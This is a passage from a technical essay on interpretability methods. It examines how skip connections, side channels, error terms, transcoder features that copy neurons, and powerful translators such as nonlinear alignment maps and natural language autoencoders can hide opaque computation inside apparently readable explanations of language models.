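Paulo and colleagues add the skip because of a difference in rank, the number of independent directions in which a linear map's output can vary. While the same neurons stay active, a ReLU MLP is a linear map, usually of fairly high rank. A transcoder is also linear while the same latents stay active, but its rank is at most k, the number of active latents. In Pythia 160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, a transcoder with 32 active latents can follow changes in at most 32 directions at a time.

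Suppose that an MLP subtracts a tenth of its input in addition to doing more interesting computation. The subtraction affects all 768 directions, so 32 latents cannot reproduce it, but a skip connection can do so exactly if S is −0.1 times the identity matrix. The latents can then represent the rest of the MLP's computation.

The table shows how much cross-entropy loss rose when Paulo and colleagues replaced an MLP's output with each kind of reconstruction.

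| Model and number of active latents | SAE | Transcoder without skip | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M, 32 | 0.49% | not reported | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 1.50% | not reported | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

The largest improvement over an SAE is on Gemma 2 2B, but that comparison both replaces the SAE with a transcoder and adds a skip. Only the Pythia 160M results separate these changes. On that model, the plain transcoder did worse than the SAE, and adding a skip to it cut the rise in loss by 41% with 32 active latents and by 60% with 64. The 60% figure is less reliable because the plain transcoder did worse with 64 latents than with 32, when extra latents should help.

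Adding the skip connection did not reduce interpretability. For Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, the automated interpretability score was 80.9% with the skip, 78.7% without it and 70.2% for the SAE. A related test of whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent gave 86.4%, 85.4% and 74.6%, respectively.

Both tests used a sample of about 500 latents, and S is not a latent, so no score covers it. In Pythia 160M, S has about 590,000 entries. The skip could raise the scores by taking over the parts of the computation that are hardest to describe. Paulo and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that the skip keeps the latents from redundantly reproducing a linear map. If so, the latents are easier to read, but some of what made them hard to read has moved into S.

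### How much does the skip carry?

Comparing two separately trained transcoders doesn't show what the skip connection contributes, because the skip may learn computation that the latents would have learned without it. A direct test would replace Sx in a trained skip transcoder with its average over many tokens and measure the loss again. The result might depend on whether the test used FVU or KL divergence, as it did for Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned MLPs. Paulo and colleagues left a deeper analysis of S to future work.

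In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, from the same month, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the readable part of a skip transcoder can do. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. They then gave Llama 3 8B a written description of each latent and had it predict how strongly the latent would respond to a passage. They adjusted the predictions so that each latent had a realistic distribution of strengths, and used them in place of the true values. The model's loss rose to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on only 10–15% of the data, compared with about 25% when the transcoder used the true strengths.

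The descriptions were too vague about when a latent should be inactive. Even if the predictions were right for 99% of inactive latents, more than 300 would wrongly become active on each token, ten times the 32 that should be. Before adjustment, the predictions were right for only about 80% of inactive latents. A description can therefore do well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still be useless for running the model.

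The rewritten model did about as well as a baseline that Paulo and Belrose describe both as setting the MLP's output to zero and as predicting that every latent is inactive. With a skip connection these are different, because Sx + b₂ remains when all the latents are off. If the baseline kept the skip, the descriptions added almost nothing. If the baseline removed it, errors in the predicted strengths cancelled whatever the skip contributed. The descriptions fail in either case, but only the first would show that the skip provided most of the useful computation.

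The choice of what to reconstruct can also make a skip look better than it is. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to S turns a skip transcoder for an MLP into one for the residual stream. The latents stay the same, so we understand no more than before, but the target now includes the layer's input, which the skip copies perfectly. Suppose the MLP's output has a tenth of the variance of the residual stream, and the transcoder leaves 30% of that variance unexplained. Its FVU is 0.30 as a model of the MLP but 0.03 as a model of the residual stream.

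### The case for a linear skip

A matrix is at least much simpler than an MLP. Paulo and colleagues suggest interpreting S with singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of simple steps:

S = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each step measures the input along one direction v, multiplies the result by s, and writes it along another direction u. S would be an explanation if a few steps produced nearly all of its output and their directions had clear meanings. But there can be as many steps as dimensions, 768 in Pythia 160M. The method also forces the v directions to be perpendicular to each other, and likewise the u directions. If a model stores features in overlapping directions, these perpendicular directions need not match them, so each step may mix several features.

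The skip causes less trouble in circuit analysis. Dunefsky and colleagues valued transcoders for giving each pair of features a fixed connection weight, and a linear skip preserves this. If an earlier feature writes direction d and a later one reads with weights e, the connection through the skip has weight eᵀSd on every prompt, once the analyst freezes the normalisation. The same influence through the original MLP would depend on which neurons were active.

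A linear skip also keeps an honest account of upstream errors. If earlier dictionaries describe the input as a sum of features plus an error ε, then

Sx = z₁Sd₁ + z₂Sd₂ + … + Sb + Sε

An attribution graph can trace each term to its source and count Sε as error, so in a circuit the skip's output is about as readable as its input. The problem is greater when someone studies a single transcoder, because the score then counts all of Sx as part of the explanation even if nobody has broken x into features. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be better for finding circuits because their errors are smaller, but they did not test this. The skip would probably also clutter the graph, since a dense matrix gives almost every earlier feature a small connection to almost every later one.

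### Side channels in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied the same design for longer in concept bottleneck models, which mostly classify images. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named and labelled, such as whiskers and a tail, and then predicts the class, for example "cat", from those concepts alone. The named concepts rarely contain everything the task needs, so accuracy drops. Many later versions therefore add a side channel z, a set of unnamed numbers computed from the image, and predict the class y = f(c, z) from the concepts c and z.

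*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two properties that are often both called "interpretable". A model is functionally interpretable if the function that computes its prediction is simple, such as a linear layer. It is representation interpretable if the inputs to that function have meanings. In their example, a linear layer reads one side-channel neuron that already encodes the answer. Anyone can see how the layer computes its prediction from the neuron, but that doesn't explain how the model arrived at the answer. The argument that a skip matrix is harmless because it is linear has the same problem.

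To measure reliance on the side channel, Debot and Marra replace z with a value that does not depend on the image and count how often the prediction stays the same:

SIS = share of inputs on which f(c, z) and f(c, fixed z) give the same answer

A sidechannel independence score (SIS) of 1 means that removing the side channel never changes the answer. With 1,000 test images, the paper's statistical bound puts the score within about 4 percentage points of its true value at 95% confidence (the paper's worked example gives 2). The score needs a baseline, though. If a model answers "young" for 80% of faces, a version without the side channel that always answers "young" scores 0.8 without using the concepts.

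Debot and Marra tested five designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add. When they trained the models only for accuracy, the scores were low on both tasks. The models used the side channel even in the digit task, where the concepts are the digits themselves and a flexible enough f needs nothing else.

The test itself may explain part of the low score. The models trained only for accuracy had not been given a fixed z during training. For those with a vector side channel, Debot and Marra set z to its average over the training images, which may be unlike any real value. Some wrong answers could therefore come from the unfamiliar input. The same problem complicates experiments that remove SAE errors.

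A simple predictor can also use the side channel for computation it can't do itself. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear layer can compute this from the two concepts, but the side channel can supply "first without second" and "second without first", so the layer only has to add them. The side channel then carries no new information about the image, but it does the reasoning that the linear layer was supposed to make visible. On the digit task, designs with linear predictors were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate otherwise.

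This is also why Debot and Marra reject the older completeness score, which measures how much information the side channel adds beyond the concepts. A linear layer that puts all its weight on one side-channel neuron gets a perfect completeness score if the concepts could in principle predict that neuron.

Training can reduce a model's dependence on the side channel. Debot and Marra added a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. The most accurate linear models for the celebrity photographs scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed neurons before the penalty was added, whereas the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair afterward. Much of the original reliance on the side channel was evidently unnecessary, even though the concepts in this dataset do not fully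 determine the answers.

### Can leakage be harmless?

In this literature, leakage means that the representation of a concept carries information that does not belong to the concept. For example, a predictor might use the difference between "whiskers" scores of 0.91 and 0.93 to identify a cat's breed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts side channels as another route for leakage and argues that a model usually needs some leakage. If the concepts omit information the task requires, the model must get it elsewhere or make mistakes.

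He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, X the image, Y the correct label and R the leftover part of the representation. Sufficiency requires that

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where I(Y; X | C) is the information that the image gives about the label once the concepts are known. In other words, R holds everything useful that the concepts lack. Localisation requires that the useful information about each concept sits in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the model's error on the task when every concept has its true value.

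The model in his main example identifies bird species from 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units. It was right 73.31% of the time, against 47.61% for a model without leakage. It predicted the concepts almost as well, and its accuracy improved more when people corrected those predictions. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two models without leakage that had different random starting points. Without the extra training term, the overlap fell to 2.01.

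The gap of almost 26 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the unnamed units contribute. That contribution can be large even with similar weights, because 500 modest weights can add up to more than five large ones. If each of the five concept weights were 1 and each of the 500 unnamed weights were 0.1, the unnamed units would account for 50 of the total weight of 55, yet none of them would appear in the top five.

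The correction test has a similar weakness. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with his extra term but without a bottleneck or direct training to predict concepts. It too became more accurate when he set chosen neurons to the true concept values. He takes this as evidence that the term works, but it also means a model can respond well to corrections while most of its information bypasses those neurons.

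He concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concepts are incomplete, and he leaves aside the concern that leakage lets models exploit accidental patterns in the data. He answers the charge that leaky models are uninterpretable by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. The last claim is doubtful, because a model without leakage does fully explain its own predictions from the concepts onward, even though those predictions are often wrong.

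The disagreement with Debot and Marra comes partly from the data. On the celebrity photographs, a model could do without much of its side channel and lose almost no accuracy, while on birds, with 22 concepts, a model with a strict bottleneck lost more than a third of its accuracy. Where the side channel is needed, people can still use the named part if they know how large the unnamed part is.

### A language model with unnamed concepts

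Guide Labs built this design into a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An automatic system labelled the training text with 33,732 named concepts. Just before the model predicts a token, a concept module splits its final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and ε is the remainder, h − k − u, like an SAE's error term. The three terms therefore always add up to h, however good or bad the concepts are. The step from h to the output scores is linear, so every token's score also divides exactly into three contributions, one each from k, u and ε.

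Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the prediction goes through the concepts with

concept contribution = (|k part| + |u part|) / (|k part| + |u part| + |ε part|)

The concept contribution was 0.876 after the second stage of training. This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, even though training pushes u to match whatever the named concepts leave out. If the named part of a token's score were 2, the unnamed part 5 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution would be 0.875, but named concepts would supply only a quarter of the total. An unnamed concept may have a clear meaning, as an SAE feature may, but someone has to work out what it is.

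Limiting how many concepts can be active makes the job easier. In the second stage, Madsen and colleagues allowed at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts to be active per token. They also switched off ε at random more often during training, to discourage the model from relying on it.

When Madsen and colleagues removed ε from a smaller test model, concept contribution rose to 1, which they point out is true by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance, and they kept ε. The size of ε seems to depend partly on the budget for unnamed concepts. When they compressed the directions of those concepts to save parameters, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the model's performance stayed the same.

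Information can also leak into the named concepts. Early in training, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels, so that the model could not use the predictions to carry other information. When they phased this out completely while pretraining a small model, its performance did not change. But a language model rating whether each concept's direction promoted words matching its name gave an average of only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the true labels were still used half the time. Concept contribution would not reveal this failure, because it counts a concept even if its name is misleading.

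The division into concepts also applies only to the final activation. 32 ordinary transformer layers produce that activation, and the concept module does not explain how they detect concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their guarantee covers specific questions about what contributed to an output, not every neuron or attention head.

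## Do learned features copy the model's own neurons?

Error terms, skip connections and unnamed concepts sit beside the features that people can read, but those features can also reproduce pieces of the original model. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP, whose output is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, so it can imitate the MLP well by learning the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features copy neurons in this way. Whether this is a problem depends on whether people can understand neurons, a question that several research groups reopened in 2026.

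### Matching a feature to a neuron

The models that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied have gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the activation x with two sets of weights, g and u:

a = σ(g·x) · (u·x)

The neuron then adds a times a fixed direction d to the layer's output. For large positive inputs, σ leaves its input almost unchanged, so a ≈ (g·x)(u·x). The neuron is then most sensitive to changes in x along

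(u·x)g + (g·x)u

If g·x and u·x are both 3, the direction is 3(g + u). If g·x is 3 and u·x is −3, the neuron's activation is negative and the direction is 3(u − g). Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder (the weights it reads with) and decoder (the direction it writes) both closely match those of the same neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close don't arise by chance, because two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

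How strongly a neuron fired also predicted whether its neuron feature was active, with a median AUC of about 0.98. However, the features fired only about a third as often as the neurons, so each feature mainly copies its neuron's stronger activations.

### How common are neuron features?

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives results for the Gemma 3 family at two-thirds of each model's depth, using a threshold of 0.6.

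| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features fire, on average, over ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows partly because larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size.

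Whether neuron features supply over half of late-layer activations depends on the threshold and which layers are counted. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, their share ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. It was usually lower in the first half. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%.

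### Do the other features match anything in the MLP?

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs that the remaining features also describe the original layer. They first compared Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features:

J = d₁e₁ᵀ + d₂e₂ᵀ + …

where e is a feature's encoder and d is its decoder. Treating each matrix as one long vector, they measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B it was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the others reached only about 0.05.

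This comparison does not automatically favour copies. If the MLP's Jacobian is the sum of two equally large terms from perpendicular neurons, a feature that copies one neuron and a feature that reads and writes an even blend of both have the same similarity, 1/√2 or about 0.71. The low score therefore suggests that most of the other features are not simple blends of active neurons. But a Jacobian describes only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions. A feature might describe small changes badly and still respond correctly when one phrase replaces another.

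They next trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer with different random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder.

| Transcoder design and dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| TopK, 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| TopK, 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |
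| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | 19% at most |

In the TopK transcoders, most recurring features were neuron features except at the largest size. Increasing the number of features from 256,000 to a million added few recurring ones, and their total stayed close to 20,480, which counts each neuron in the layer twice, once for each sign. Recurring features accounted for 14% to 30% of activations, so most of what an analyst sees in such a transcoder would change after retraining.

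The JumpReLU result is an exception, because at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what these features are. The Gemma Scope transcoders in the first table also use JumpReLU, so the TopK results are weak evidence that those transcoders' other features are arbitrary.

The remaining test measured how far training had moved each feature's encoder from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, neuron features had moved so far that their similarity to the starting direction was about zero. The median similarity for the other features was 0.48, and many had barely moved. Neuron features fire more often and so receive more training, but this did not fully explain the difference. JumpReLU was again an exception, because most of its active features had moved far from their starting directions, whether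 or not they matched a neuron.

A transcoder's starting point also affects how many neurons it copies. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' reading directions, 92% of features had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also reached the same loss faster from the neuron start. The number of neuron features therefore depends partly on how researchers train the transcoder, and doesn't directly measure how many neurons are the right units.

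### Removing the copies from an addition circuit

Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that wrote to the same part of the activation. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons and 24 matched less well.

| Contributions removed from the MLP output | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
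| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 less closely matched features | No noticeable drop |

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the group of 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. However, removing both groups did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 less closely matched features apparently carry some of the signal too. The model may have enough left to add correctly when only those 24 are missing.

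Cross-layer transcoders may have a related problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two of them and found that features matching no neuron generally put more than 80% of their squared output weight into later layers, while a group of closely matched features put about half there. If the unmatched features don't correspond to real steps in the MLP, some of the shortcuts that make these transcoders' graphs compact may not exist in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary.

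### Using the neurons as the replacement

If transcoders relearn neurons, an analyst could skip the transcoder and keep only the strongest neurons on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this and achieved the low KL divergence mentioned at the start, but they relied on a linear map W trained to correct the neurons' combined output. Without W, keeping only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1.

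W is a dense matrix with about 6.6 million entries per layer, which nobody has interpreted. Unlike a skip connection, though, it carries nothing around the neurons. Because it is linear,

W(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …) = a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂) + …

so its effect is to give every neuron a new output direction, apart from a constant that the correction also adds. An analyst could inspect the new directions, but they are no longer the model's own. Training also chose them partly to reduce KL, and the transcoders in the comparison received no such correction. The result is good evidence that a few strong neurons hold most of what the model's predictions need, and weaker evidence that neurons make better units than transcoder features.

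The comparison requires pruning the neurons, because a graph built from all of them has no error nodes and so has a perfect replacement score of 1.0. The complete MLP gets that score by keeping everything, like the coordinate dictionary described at the start. With 10 to 100 units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not.

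### When is copying a neuron a failure?

A transcoder feature that copies a neuron nobody can understand only gives that neuron a new label. If the neuron has a clear meaning, the feature correctly describes something the model computes, but an analyst would still have reason to ask what the transcoder adds, since the neuron was available without training anything.

Researchers moved to learned features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, and a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. On that view, much of what late-layer transcoders show is the same mixtures under new labels.

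Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this view was mostly wrong for modern models. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, suggested that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses grow out of one another during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

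The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as offshoots or as separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such choices and with the auditor's cutoff for weak activations, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since Paulo and Belrose found that descriptions can do well on balanced examples and still be useless for running a model. In a harder test, the language model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and those predictions repaired 73% of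 the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This result is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because they replaced a whole layer of latents at once.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Looking at contributions helps an analyst read a neuron's effect, but it doesn't explain how the model recognised either John.

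In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where it would create too much interference.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Even if each neuron is readable, a prediction may depend on too many of them for a person to follow. Tigges and colleagues reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's loss by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (the experts) and sends each token to a few of them. inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2% covers only those chosen experts. Tigges and colleagues left intact another expert that runs on every token. If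 that expert is counted, the pruned model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts measure what it takes to preserve nearly all of a model's performance on general text. A single task can need far fewer, as in the agreement circuit of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. They also don't test whether each neuron has a clear meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

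Sorting tokens between experts may account for some of the apparent clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the model's own router. The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

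Readable neurons also have practical limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What transcoders can separate

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are easy to interpret mainly when they fire strongly. They showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of strengths. A neuron feature fires less often than its neuron and may therefore be easier to interpret, because it leaves out the weaker, mixed activations.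 The study has no systematic human evaluation and describes only strong activations in detail.

Transcoders had their clearest advantage over neurons on two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the unit that best detected it in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. They then checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. However, neurons detected the phrases very well when the test could combine eight of them, with an average AUC of at least 0.98 in every layer. The neurons evidently hold the information jointly, while the transcoder gives many of the phrases their own feature. This depends on training, because an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B matched only 2.6% of the phrases.

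Transcoder features can also combine a few mixed neurons into a feature with a clearer meaning. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons at layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". Four neurons were enough to approximate the output direction of one such feature with a similarity of 0.85. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features. The model may build the "red" feature from several neurons, or the feature may be a convenient category that exists only in the transcoder.

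## Can the tool that translates the model do the computing itself?

If a transcoder's "red" feature has no counterpart in the model, the transcoder has supplied some of the structure it was supposed to reveal. The risk of this grows with the power of the tool. Some methods use a large trained function to translate between a model's activations and a readable explanation, and this translator may do the computation that the explanation attributes to the model. The explanation then needs no error terms or uninterpreted features, because the opaque part is in the translator. This can happen when researchers match a network to a simple algorithm or train a language model to describe activations in English.

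### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a complicated system to carry out a simpler algorithm. A standard example is a task with four objects, x₁ to x₄, in which a network has to compute

y = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate values, *left* (whether the first pair matches) and *right* (whether the second pair does), and then compares them. Anyone who claims that a network uses this algorithm has to specify which part of its activations holds *left* and which holds *right*.

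An alignment map, φ, rewrites an activation as a list of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to *left* and some to *right*. The map has to be reversible so that the researcher can change a coordinate and convert the result back into an activation.

Researchers test the map with interchange interventions. Suppose both pairs match in one input, and only the second pair matches in another. They run the network on both, copy the *left* coordinates from the second run into the first, convert back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish. If those coordinates hold *left*, the answer should change from "yes" to "no", because *left* is now false and *right* is still true. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

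The usual procedure, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Training therefore rewards φ for anything that produces the right answer, including computing that answer itself.

A small circuit shows how a map can do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to make a different point, that one can divide the same system into variables in more than one way. The circuit solves the task for objects that are each 0 or 1, and it has two internal variables. One holds *left*. The other already holds the final answer, which the output copies. No variable holds *right*, but a reversible map can define *right* as true whenever the two variables agree. (If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too.)

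Under this map, the circuit behaves exactly like the two-step algorithm. But when a researcher changes *right*, the map has to convert the change back into the circuit's own variables. It does this by comparing the new *right* with *left* and writing the result where the final answer goes. The map therefore performs the algorithm's last step, and the circuit only copies the result.

### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

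Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If φ can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some φ gives an IIA of 100%.

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| One could list all possible inputs, as with texts | Leaves far more real numbers than inputs |
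| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Keeps all information about the input available to φ |
| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Lets φ⁻¹ force any answer |
| The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Gives each variable its own place, in the right order |
| The network solves the task | Makes network and algorithm agree when nobody intervenes |

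The proof constructs φ so that every coordinate contains a number that identifies the whole activation, and therefore the input. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. The *left* coordinate then holds much more than a yes or no, since one could use it to calculate *left* or anything else about the input.

Now suppose a researcher copies *left* from input 7 into the run on input 12. The new list of coordinates identifies both inputs. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the proof can define φ⁻¹ to map it to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The proof does this for every possible swap, so φ⁻¹ is in effect a lookup table of the right answers.

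### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. They compared maps that leave the activations unchanged, linear maps that rotate or reflect them, and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks.

A small three-layer network was almost always right on the task with four objects. With nonlinear maps, the two-step algorithm's IIA was close to perfect in every layer of this network, but with linear maps it fell substantially in the third. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer holds *left* and *right* separately in that layer, so conclusions about where a network stores a variable can depend on the map. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task.

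The results for language models were more extreme. In the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, IIA was perfect at every model size when the weights were random. After full training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task, and their IIA was lower than with random weights.

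The theorem doesn't cover these networks because it applies only to networks that solve the task. A model with random weights has no procedure for finding the recipient, so the map must have learned one. The model only has to preserve enough information about the sentence for the map to use, and Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers almost certainly give different inputs different activations.

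The maps did not succeed with every algorithm. One algorithm for the four-object task stores a copy of x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, roughly chance, with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

### Can researchers restrict the map?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map cannot test whether two values are equal, so it could not have done the last step for Geiger and colleagues' circuit. As the largest Pythia model trained, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout.

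However, a linear map can find only what the network stores linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks seem to store information in other ways. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because researchers who forbid nonlinear maps to avoid meaningless matches may miss real mechanisms. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

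Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small models trained to predict some property from activations, because a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself. Sutter and colleagues say that debate was never settled. In their own results, though, simpler and simpler maps could achieve a perfect score as the largest Pythia model trained. The complexity needed therefore changed with what the model had learned, even when the best score stayed the same.

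Researchers can also require a map to work on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low on sentences with different names. Ordinary tests on new examples of the same kind had not exposed this problem. Geiger and colleagues likewise think generalisation and prediction are the most useful way to approach the question of which maps to allow.

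But this requirement mainly catches maps that memorise answers. A map that had learned the algorithm would generalise perfectly, even when attached to a random network. To detect that, researchers would still have to compare the trained network with an untrained one, as they also do with dictionaries.

### Translating activations into English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a far larger translator. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

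An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction, AR(z). Training minimises

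L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

with every activation scaled to a length of 1.

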